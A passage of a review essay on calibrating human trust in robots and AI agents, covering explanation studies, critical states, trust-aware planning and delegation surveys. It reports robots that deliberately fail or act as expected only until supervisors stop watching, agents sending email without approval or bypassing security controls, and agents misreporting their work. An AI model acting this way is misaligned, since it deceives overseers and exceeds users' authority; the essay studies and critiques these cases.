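Explanations made calibration worse, as measured by trust ratings. Without them, people trusted the more capable robot 2.08 points more than the less capable one. With confidence statements, the difference was only 0.03, even though one robot still had a broken camera. But people made much better decisions with the less capable robot when it explained itself.

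The two rates explain why, and we can work them out from the table if we assume that every group saw the same share of errors. This is possible because the low-ability robot was wrong 16.7% of the time and participants had only two options, so anyone who rejected a wrong report made the correct decision.

| Explanation from the low-ability robot | Correct reports accepted | Wrong reports rejected |
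|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 43% |
| Confidence | 96% | 72% |
| Sensor readings | 91% | 66% |

These rough estimates suggest that explanations helped people accept good reports and reject bad ones. Wang and colleagues think people may have trusted the low-ability robot more because its explanations made it more useful. A robot that flags its doubtful reports arguably deserves more trust than one with the same camera that gives no warning. A score that compares trust with accuracy alone would count this extra trust as overtrust.

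Explanations made no significant difference with the high-ability robot, and people still ignored some of its reports even though it was never wrong. Confidence statements also led people to think they understood how the low-ability robot made its decisions, although a percentage doesn't explain that. Someone who heard only percentages could learn when to be careful, but would not know that the camera needed replacing.

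### When explanations help people catch mistakes

Studies of software advisers have found that explanations often add little. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people working with an AI did better than either could alone, but explanations did not appear to help more than displaying the AI's confidence. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing confidence levels improved people's reliance, while detailed reasoning hardly changed it.

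Cohen and colleagues studied this more closely in three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by completing a pattern of shapes. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence barely changed. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

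In the other two experiments, each group of 20 people received a different kind of help. One experiment used the visual puzzles, and the other used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten problems in each. The table compares a written explanation by a language model with a display of the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer.

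| Task | Help besides the AI's answer | Agreement when it was right | Recovery when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people who read an explanation caught fewer than half as many of the AI's errors as people who saw probabilities. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper, titled *The Persuasion Paradox*, emphasized results like this and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase people's confidence in AI and reliance on it. In August 2026, the researchers changed the title and softened the conclusion. The revised paper reports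 that the differences in error recovery on the puzzles were not statistically significant (p = .055).

The groups were small, so the study could have missed a real difference. The study also used one AI model for the answers with explanations and another for those with probabilities, so the wrong answers may have been easier to spot in one group.

On the logic questions, the written explanation gave the best results on every measure. Only the people who received it scored above the 60% they would have got by always copying the AI. Differences in recovery were significant here, but the paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy, so one may be a copying error.

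Cohen and colleagues suggest that the form of the explanation matters. A reader can check a written argument about a passage against the passage, but has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. They also note that the AI often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers on the logic questions. Stated confidence can help people catch mistakes only if it tends to be lower when the agent is wrong, as it was for Wang and colleagues' low-ability robot.

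Since the right kind of help depends on the task, a system might also offer help only some of the time. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* describes a method that uses a person's history with an AI to predict whether they will assign it the next task if they see a cue about its abilities, and whether they will if they don't. The method shows the cue only if doing so would bring the person's reliance closer to the AI's chance of success. In tests, it calibrated reliance with fewer cues.

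### Showing people what a robot does when it matters

Explanations accompany individual reports, but people may also need to decide in advance whether to use a robot at all. They cannot tell from a statistic such as a million miles without an accident which situations the robot would handle badly. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing people how a robot acts in its critical states, the situations where its actions matter most.

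They find these states with the robot's own estimates of how well each action will turn out. If Q(s, a) is the total reward the robot expects after taking action a in situation s, the situation is critical when

highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold that the designer chooses. For illustration, suppose a car can take four actions. On an empty road it might value them at 10, 9, 9 and 8. The average is 9, so the best action is only 1 better than average. If the car in front brakes suddenly, the values might be 10, −30, −30 and −50. The average is now −25 and the difference is 35, so this situation is critical.

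Huang and colleagues first showed 72 people either a summary of how often a program won at the video game Pong or a set of its critical states. Some of the sets contained an error. People who saw the program make the wrong move trusted it much less, but they didn't trust it significantly less when the set left out an important state or included an unimportant one. Even among those who saw only correct moves, almost half said they would take control in a similar situation.

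In the main experiment, 60 people compared two driving programs. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once every 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed only slightly more often, about once every 640 steps, but it failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Participants saw ten critical states from each program, a one-minute drive by each, or each program's actions in random situations. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine new situations.

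People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse program than from the better one, while those who had seen the drives or the random situations were not. This is evidence of calibration, because people's willingness to take over tracked a difference that the crash rates hardly showed. But the critical states didn't produce a significant difference in how much people said they trusted the two programs.

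The critical states also made people less likely to take control from either program, including the worse one. Huang and colleagues see this as a gain in trust. The change may have been helpful in some situations and dangerous in others, but the analysis did not separate situations that the worse program could handle from ones in which it failed. The method is also demanding, because users have to know the task well enough to notice when something important is missing.

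### Robots that plan around a person's trust

A robot can also adapt its actions to how much a person trusts it. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves.

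| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot plans with a trust-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard method for planning when something important is hidden, which here is the person's trust. The robot works as follows:

1. It starts with a probability for each level of trust from 1 to 7.
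2. For each level, it estimates how likely the person thinks it is to succeed with each object. Call this b.
3. It predicts whether the person will let it continue. If success is worth s points and failure f, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = bs + (1 − b)f.
4. It reaches for an object and sees what the person does. If the person lets it take the glass, for example, it raises its estimate of their trust.
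5. It updates that estimate again after the outcome, since trust tends to rise after a success and fall after a failure.
6. It chooses each object by looking ahead to the total points the team can expect, including the effect of each outcome on later decisions.

Suppose a person thinks the robot has a 60% chance of success with any object. For the glass, x is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8, so the person lets the robot continue only 14% of the time. If their estimate rises to 90%, x becomes 1.8 and they let it continue 86% of the time. For a bottle, the same rise increases the probability that they let it continue only from 65% to 71%. The robot should start with the bottles, which people will mostly let it take, and leave the glass until they trust it more.

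Chen and colleagues estimated the model's parameters from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online. A model that included trust predicted their choices slightly better than one that did not (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40). It also had several more parameters, so an improvement this small is weak evidence that trust affected people's choices.

The planner was still useful. Chen and colleagues compared it with a robot that ignored trust and started with the glass, first with 201 people online and then with 20 people and a real robot. Teams with the trust-aware robot earned significantly more points in both experiments. Online, people took over 54% less often when it reached for the can and 31% less often when it reached for the glass. With the real robot, they never took over when it reached for the can, and took over 71% less often when it reached for the glass. Yet average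 trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. The trust-aware robot did better because people trusted it enough by the time it reached for the glass.

The robot never failed in these experiments, so it only had to overcome undertrust. Chen and colleagues studied overtrust in simulation, with a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time. It could also fail on purpose, and successes with the bottles earned only 0.3 points. This robot began with the can. If the simulated person let it continue, it inferred that they trusted it too much and deliberately failed with the bottles, so that they would take over when it reached for the glass. It averaged −1.36 points over 10,000 runs, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise trust. This result shows that the most trusted robot need not be the most useful, though real people might react differently to a robot that keeps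 dropping bottles.

Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, apply a similar idea to a robot whose map is more accurate than its supervisor's. The best route may therefore look like a mistake to the supervisor. While trust is low, the robot takes the route the supervisor expects, even if it is less efficient. Once trust is high and the supervisor watches less often, the robot takes the best route.

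They tested this with 79 students, mostly in computer science and engineering, who each supervised a robot for ten rounds. In each round, the students could watch the robot and stop it if necessary, or earn extra points by labelling images. The robot followed the trust-aware policy, always took the expected route, always took the best one, or chose between the two routes at random. They analysed only the students who watched in more than three rounds.

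By the last round, trust averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always took the best route. Trust rose fastest with the robot that always took the expected route, but not significantly faster than with the trust-aware robot. The total cost, including the time students spent watching, was 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the one that always took the expected route.

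Most of this difference probably comes from a single task, shown to students who reached the highest level of trust, in which the expected route cost 500 and the best route cost 19. A robot that took the expected route in six such rounds would accumulate a cost of 3,000. In the first task, the routes cost 8 and 6, so taking the best route on maps like that one would save little.

### Is it manipulation?

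A robot that plans to change someone's trust may seem manipulative. The simulated robot fails with bottles it could easily lift, which gives the person a false belief about its abilities. Zahedi and colleagues' robot does what its supervisors expect until they stop watching closely, and a robot with a bad goal would have reason to do the same.

Chen and colleagues can reply that their robot maximises the team's points and uses trust only as a means to that end. The robot lowers a person's trust when it is too high. Chen and colleagues also assume that the person and the robot share the same measure of success, so the person has no reason to expect deception.

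This reply holds only if the goals match, because the planning method works for any goal. The hurried search robot could use it to earn a soldier's trust with several careful reports, then send the soldier unprotected into a building that might be unsafe to save time.

Zahedi and colleagues consider the related risk that the robot's own map or model of the task is wrong. They suggest making the robot uncertain about its model and penalizing it heavily for failures that happen while nobody is watching, so that it doesn't lead its supervisor to trust it completely when that isn't warranted. This would guard against modeling errors, but it would guard against bad priorities only if the designer based the penalty on what the supervisor cares about.

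Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, uses "assurance" to mean anything about an agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. He argues that assurances cannot force a person to act. But a robot can mislead people without forcing them to do anything.

A better test is whether the method would still work if the person knew about it. Starting with the bottles would, because the robot can lift them and each success is real evidence of its skill. Deliberate failure would not, because a person who knew the robot was dropping bottles on purpose would learn nothing about how it handles glass. Chen and colleagues' robot arm could not speak, but a robot that can speak could say that it will probably drop the glass. Zahedi and colleagues' method also allows a robot to explain how its map differs from the supervisor's, which is more honest than waiting until the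 supervisor looks away.

### Repairing trust or aiming for enough of it

Researchers have also studied how to restore trust after a robot makes a mistake. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) lists apologies, promises, compensation, explanations and expressions of regret, and notes that most of these strategies come from research on trust between people. These strategies seem to have limits. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley, 2023) describes a study in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore trust after three mistakes.

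One concern in that study is that people may lose the benefits of robots that could learn from their errors. But whether lasting distrust is a problem depends on the robot. Three mistakes can be good evidence that a robot is unreliable, and an apology doesn't change that. If the fault remains, restoring people's trust produces overtrust.

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) propose aiming for sufficient trust instead. How much trust a team needs depends on the task and can change during a mission, even if the robot has done nothing wrong. The team can respond by building trust, reducing it if the robot no longer suits the task, or giving people more control so that the task requires less trust.

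For example, suppose a soldier gains 1 point by following a correct report from the robot and loses 9 by following a wrong one. Following the robot is then worthwhile only if it is right more than 90% of the time. If the robot is right 80% of the time and the soldier knows it, the soldier's trust is accurate but too low to justify following the robot. The team could let the soldier look through the robot's camera before entering, which might reduce the average loss from a wrong report to 3 points. Following the robot would then be worthwhile if it were right more than 75% of the time, so the soldier could rely on it with the same level of trust as before.

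Persuading the soldier that the robot is right 95% of the time would also produce enough trust, but the soldier would then be overtrusting the robot. When a task requires more trust than a robot deserves, the team has to improve the robot or lower the requirement. Webb and Hunt suggest monitoring trust during a mission through signs such as eye movements or how closely people's movements match the robot's. These signs could show how much people trust the robot, but the team would also need to know how much trust the robot deserves.

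Webb and Hunt's framework is an outline and still needs testing as a whole. It deals with goals mainly by leaving them to people. If a robot has to choose between surveying a building and helping to evacuate a civilian, they think it should ideally pass the decision to a human. They doubt that robots in high-risk settings can align themselves with human values, so they make people responsible for keeping the robot's goals and tasks in line with the team's values.

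### Calibrating beliefs about goals

None of the experiments by Wang, Cohen, Huang, Chen, Zahedi and their colleagues tested whether people's trust could be matched to an agent's goals. Chen and colleagues explicitly assumed that trust depends mainly on how capable the robot seems. In the other experiments, the robot or program differed in accuracy, training, explanations or choice of route, but it was always trying to do what the person wanted.

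Wang and colleagues came close to such a test. Their software can change the robot's reward weights and generate explanations that mention the danger of entering without gear and the delay the gear will cause, but the 2016 experiment used neither feature. Participants also answered questions about the robot's benevolence and integrity, but the paper analyses only trust in its ability, because the explanations addressed ability.

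Other studies cover parts of the problem. Players of Xie and colleagues' drone game often formed accurate beliefs about how much risk the drone would take. Bhat and Shi changed the agent's goals to suit the person, which makes the agent more trustworthy but doesn't help people judge it. In the transparency experiments, no version of the robot had worse morals for people to detect.

Kox and colleagues compared mistakes with deliberate choices, which is close to comparing competence with goals, but they studied how people's trust responds to harm and recovers from it. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues studied whether an explanation can restore trust after a robot declines a request. People working elsewhere cannot see why the robot declined and may doubt its integrity, even if it had a good reason.

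To test whether people can match their trust to a robot's goals, an experimenter could give the cautious and hurried search robots equally good sensors, then tell only half the people working with each robot its true priorities. The experimenter would set everyone's pay so that wearing the gear is worthwhile above the cautious robot's threshold of 5%. Participants would then share the cautious robot's goals but not those of the hurried robot, whose threshold is about 47%.

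People who understood the hurried robot would follow only its advice to wear the gear, while people who understood the cautious robot would follow all its advice. If people relied less on both robots after hearing the priorities, they would have become warier but not better calibrated. The experimenter should also ask everyone what their robot would recommend at a 30% chance of a threat, to learn whether people who didn't adjust their reliance had misunderstood the robot's goals or had understood them and followed the robot anyway.

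This experiment would work only for robots whose priorities someone has written down. For a robot that learned its behaviour, critical states might reveal them. Suppose again that an injury costs five times as much as the delay, and compare a building that certainly contains a threat with one that certainly doesn't. Both robots recommend the gear in the first and no gear in the second, so their advice is identical. Their scores on Huang and colleagues' formula are not:

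| | Threat certain | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious robot (weights of 0.8 on health and 0.2 on time) | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Hurried robot (weights of 0.3 and 0.7) | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The cautious robot weights avoiding an injury 19 times as heavily as avoiding an unnecessary delay, while the hurried robot weights the two almost equally. An experimenter could show people each robot's most critical buildings and ask which robot would send them into a building unprotected at a 30% chance of a threat. If people answered correctly, designers could reveal a robot's priorities without relying on its own reports, provided that the values the designers read from the robot are the ones it acts on.

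## Does trust lead people to accept agents and hand work to them?

People can trust an agent and still reject it, like an owner who returns a good espresso machine because it looks gaudy. They can also hand work to an agent they distrust because they lack the time or skill to do it themselves. Researchers nevertheless often treat trust as the main step towards acceptance, and some use one to measure the other.

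### Accepting a robot

*Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance* (Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes accepting a robot as a precise instrument (functional acceptance) from accepting its judgement about everyday life (social acceptance). In the experiment, 56 adults answered questions in front of iCub, a humanoid robot. The questions were either functional, with a factual answer (which of two bottles was heavier), or social, without one (whether a swimming cap or flip-flops matter more at a pool). Unless the answer was obvious, a hidden operator made the robot disagree with the participant, who could then switch to the robot's answer.

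On average, participants switched to iCub's answer in 31.5% of functional disagreements and 19.9% of social ones. Gaudiello and colleagues take this to mean that people trusted the robot's technical skill more than its social sense. Some comments support this interpretation, with several participants saying they would rather rely on iCub's perception than their own, although a musician kept to her own judgement of pitch. But the social questions had no right answer, so participants had less reason to change their minds, whatever they thought of the robot.

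The researchers also doubt that people must trust a robot's technical skill before they trust its social sense, because three participants followed iCub on most of the social questions but on no more than half of the functional ones. But there were only three social questions. If everyone had a 20% chance of switching to iCub's answer on each, about six of the 56 participants would have switched on at least two by chance.

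The study can't show whether trust leads to acceptance, because it defines acceptance as trust in the robot's abilities and measures both by how often people switched. It also didn't require participants to decide whether to keep the robot.

Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2022), in *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home*, planned experiments on whether watching a care robot learn makes people more willing to adopt it. Participants would watch a robot learn to cut a banana and put the right medicine on a plate. The robot would either download the skill or learn it by trial and error, from a person's demonstrations, or from a person pressing buttons for good and bad attempts. All versions would end up equally skilled. Participants would then watch tests with a sharp metal knife and prescription drugs, and could press a stop button. The researchers expected that watching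 the robot learn would increase trust and adoption, and that caregivers would trust the robot less than other people did.

*Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior*, by Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, found that the robot seemed less humanlike to people when they were more involved in teaching it. Care partners thought it less successful at the medicine task than the general public did. If both groups watched the same performance, as planned, the care partners were probably applying a stricter standard to a task where mistakes can hurt a patient. People also viewed the robot more favourably when it was physically present, although the 2022 plan had predicted less trust in that case. These findings concern impressions of the robot and do not show that watching a robot learn leads people to adopt it.

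### An agent that sent the email

Software agents now send messages and change files as well as give advice. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send email. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5.

| Task | Stakes | Success | Trust | Wish to approve actions first |
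|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

In the email task, all 20 students objected that the agent had sent the message without checking with them, even though the task was to have it write and send one. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", regret that an agent did something the person would not have authorised, regardless of how well the agent did it.

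The students' comments suggest that the agent's authority to act bothered them more than its errors did. One thought it risky to let the agent send an unchecked email but added that "it did a good job". The ratings are less clear. The email task also had the lowest score for success, so the drop in trust may partly reflect a worse email. Every student also did the tasks in the same order, which may have affected the ratings. Showing some students the same email before the agent sent it would help separate these explanations. If those students trusted the agent as much as they did on the other tasks, the quality of the email would not explain the drop.

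Pochampally and colleagues argue that high stakes alone do not lower trust, since students trusted the agent to check a graded submission. But in that task the agent only identified a file, and the student could look at it before submitting. High stakes may matter much more when the agent also submits the file.

### Is exceeding authority a failure of competence or of goals?

An agent may overstep because it misunderstands an instruction, which is a failure of competence. It may also put finishing the task ahead of leaving decisions to the user, which is a poor goal match. In the email task, another possibility is that the instruction did not fully express what the student wanted. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still expected it to wait in case they wanted to add or remove something. This student doubted that the agent could know what they wanted, which is different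 from doubting its writing ability or its goals.

Pochampally and colleagues associate good output with ability and respect for limits with integrity, using Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms. That would make overstepping those limits a failure of goal match. But the students never rated the agent's integrity, so this is the researchers' interpretation.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reports of agents failing to carry out a task as the user expected. About 15.7% of these reports concerned the limits of the agent's authority. In most of these the agent did too much, for example by working outside the task or taking a serious step without asking, but in some it asked for permission too often. Mittal and colleagues left out simple lack of ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem,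 so their figures don't show whether people complain more about authority or competence.

They also asked 73 experienced users to read descriptions of failures and explain how they would respond. Among those who had experienced the failure, the most common remedy was to change the instructions, which treats the failure as a misunderstanding. For failures of authority, users tended to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. Removing an agent's access to email, for example, stops it from sending the wrong message whether it has the wrong priorities or is just clumsy, so users may not need to decide which problem they have.

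People react worse to some kinds of overstepping than to others. When an agent bypassed a security control, users rated the severity of the failure 4.24 out of 5 and their willingness to delegate again only 2.14.

### How much trust a task requires

As with the search robot, higher stakes raise the level of trust a task requires, and a chance to catch or undo mistakes lowers it. But a person who already trusts an agent enough may still want to check its work. For illustration, suppose an agent saves a student 5 minutes by writing and sending an email, but a bad email does damage worth 95 minutes. If p is the chance that the email is good, sending it unseen is worthwhile when

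5p − 95(1 − p) > 0

or when p is above 95%.

Now suppose the student can spend a minute on a preview that catches 90% of bad emails. A good email then saves 4 minutes. A bad one costs 1 minute if the student catches it and 96 if not, or 10.5 on average. Delegating with a preview is worthwhile when

4p − 10.5(1 − p) > 0

or when p is above about 72%.

A student who puts p at 97% trusts the agent enough to let it send the email unseen, and can expect to save 2 minutes by doing so. But with a preview, the student can expect to save about 3.6 minutes. In this example, the preview is the better choice until p reaches about 99%. So people who want to approve an agent's actions don't necessarily distrust it.

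Privacy is different because an agent can expose information while doing its task perfectly. A preview of the email doesn't show what else the agent read or where it sent that information. In the file-search task, several students were concerned that OpenClaw had opened financial documents unrelated to their question. If an agent has a 3% chance of leaking something, and the leak would do as much harm as losing 200 minutes, the expected harm is 6 minutes, which is more than the 5 minutes the agent could save even by writing the email perfectly. Before the agent starts, the user has to either limit what it can see or trust it with the information.

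### What people would delegate and what they do delegate

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each area of life. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their trust in an AI agent at 3.02, in a human worker at 3.41 and in a team of both at 3.43. They trusted the team about as much as the human alone and 0.41 points more than the AI alone.

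Participants also rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). The average was highest for travel, at 2.40, and lowest for mental health and emotional support, at 1.51. Each additional point of trust in the agent was associated with 0.47 points more delegation, after adjusting for factors such as expected savings and previous use of AI for the task.

Trust does not seem to fully explain how much people want to delegate. People trusted the agent 0.83 points more with travel than with mental health. If each point of trust adds 0.47 points of willingness to delegate, that difference would account for 0.39 points, less than half of the 0.89-point gap in delegation between the two areas. People who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling also wanted to delegate less, and that fear has little to do with whether the agent would do the job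 well.

Privacy concerns were high for mental health and personal finance, but they were not related to delegation once the analysis adjusted for trust. Privacy could still matter. If people who worry about it trust the agent less, and therefore delegate less, adjusting for trust would hide the effect.

Many people wanted an agent to do much of the work but leave them the final decision. One wanted it to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, in which 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The quality of the agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out both affected users' trust, how well calibrated that trust was, and how well the user and agent performed together. Pochampally and colleagues write that people in the same experiment easily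 misjudged agents whose plans seemed plausible but contained subtle errors. Approving a plan therefore protects users only if they can spot its errors.

How much people delegate can differ from how much they say they would. Ma, Iqbal and colleagues gave 20 professionals the same agent and data-science test, then compared how involved they had said they would be with how involved they were. Of the 12 with less expertise, seven were less involved than they had said and none was more involved. One designer trusted AI the least of all 20 but still left the coding to the agent, saying, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." The designer produced 63% of what the test required and rated their confidence in that work at 1 out of 5.

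In the same study, people who trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in their results and more satisfied, but their work was no more complete or valid. Two of the four questions in the trust score asked how comfortable people were with delegating, so the score partly measured willingness to delegate, which trust might explain. Xie and colleagues' drone game and the Anthropic trial also suggested that higher trust does not always go with more reliance.

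People may also keep using an agent after it lets them down. Among the 73 users in the study by Mittal and colleagues, those who had experienced a failure rated it less serious, and were more willing to delegate again, than those who had only imagined one. But all of them were experienced users, so the study probably missed people who had given up on agents after a bad failure. One participant threw out an agent's unwanted changes, redid the work and stopped relying on the agent's summaries, but was still somewhat likely to delegate to it again. When checking is easy, people can accept an agent without trusting it much.

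### What a user can know about an agent's goals

Most users can judge an agent's goals only from its record, its own account of what it is doing, and what its developer publishes.

An agent's record is the most direct evidence, but users see only part of it and remember less. Only 36 of the 73 experienced users could describe a specific failure without prompting. Of those asked about excessive flattery and apology, 81% were familiar with them, but nobody had mentioned them unprompted. Users also expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even a complete record can fit several different goals. An update can also make the record a poor guide to the current agent.

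An agent can explain things that its record doesn't show, such as why it chose one file over another. But misreporting made up 17.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit. One agent reported updating 15 files when it had updated 14, and another denied being able to send email although it had access to Gmail. These errors do not prove that the agents meant to deceive anyone, but they show that users should check important statements. Users can check which files changed, but they have no similar way to check what an agent says it wanted.

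Developers' descriptions cover goals more directly. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of that intent. Users and outside testers can compare a model's behaviour with this published standard, but it describes what the developer is aiming for, and training may not achieve it. General values also leave hard cases open. The student instructed the agent to send the email but presumably intended to send one they were happy with, so a faithful agent would have to judge whether to wait.

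An agent's behaviour also depends on the software around the model. The version of OpenClaw in the student experiment was designed to send emails without showing them first, which a user could not learn from the model's published values. A user could easily test for this by asking the agent to send an unclear message to the user's own address and seeing whether it asks a question first. Passing would be encouraging, but the agent might still act differently on a more complicated task.

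### What would show that trust causes acceptance?

Trust and acceptance can go together without trust causing acceptance. People may both trust and accept an agent because it is useful, or they may come to trust it because they use it. They may also give similar answers about trust and acceptance because both questions are in the same survey.

To test whether trust causes acceptance, an experimenter would need to change people's trust in an agent but not its price, speed or convenience. For example, the experimenter could offer everyone the same agent and show a random half an accurate, independent report that the agent's priorities match their own. Everyone would rate their trust in the agent before deciding whether to use it. Several weeks later, the experimenter would record who was still using it and for what.

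If the report works by raising trust, it should make people more willing to delegate tasks they cannot easily check or undo, but make little difference to tasks they can check without effort. Suppose the report raised the share of people who let the agent send emails from 30% to 45% but left the share who used it for simple file searches at 60%. This would be good evidence that trust affects delegation. If both shares rose equally, the report might just have made the agent more appealing. With about 160 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%.

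The experimenter could also test the reverse, whether using an agent can produce trust, by giving a random group free access to the agent for a month and checking whether their trust rises above that of people without access.

Measuring trust and acceptance repeatedly would help show which changes first. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that will measure both as people who care for older adults teach household tasks to a pair of robot arms over up to three visits. If trust on one visit predicted acceptance on the next better than acceptance predicted later trust, this would suggest that trust changes first. But the study compares people who are trained to teach the robot with people who are not, and better teaching may produce a more capable robot, which could raise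 trust and acceptance separately. The participants will also work in a research house, so they will not have to decide whether to keep the robot in their own homes.
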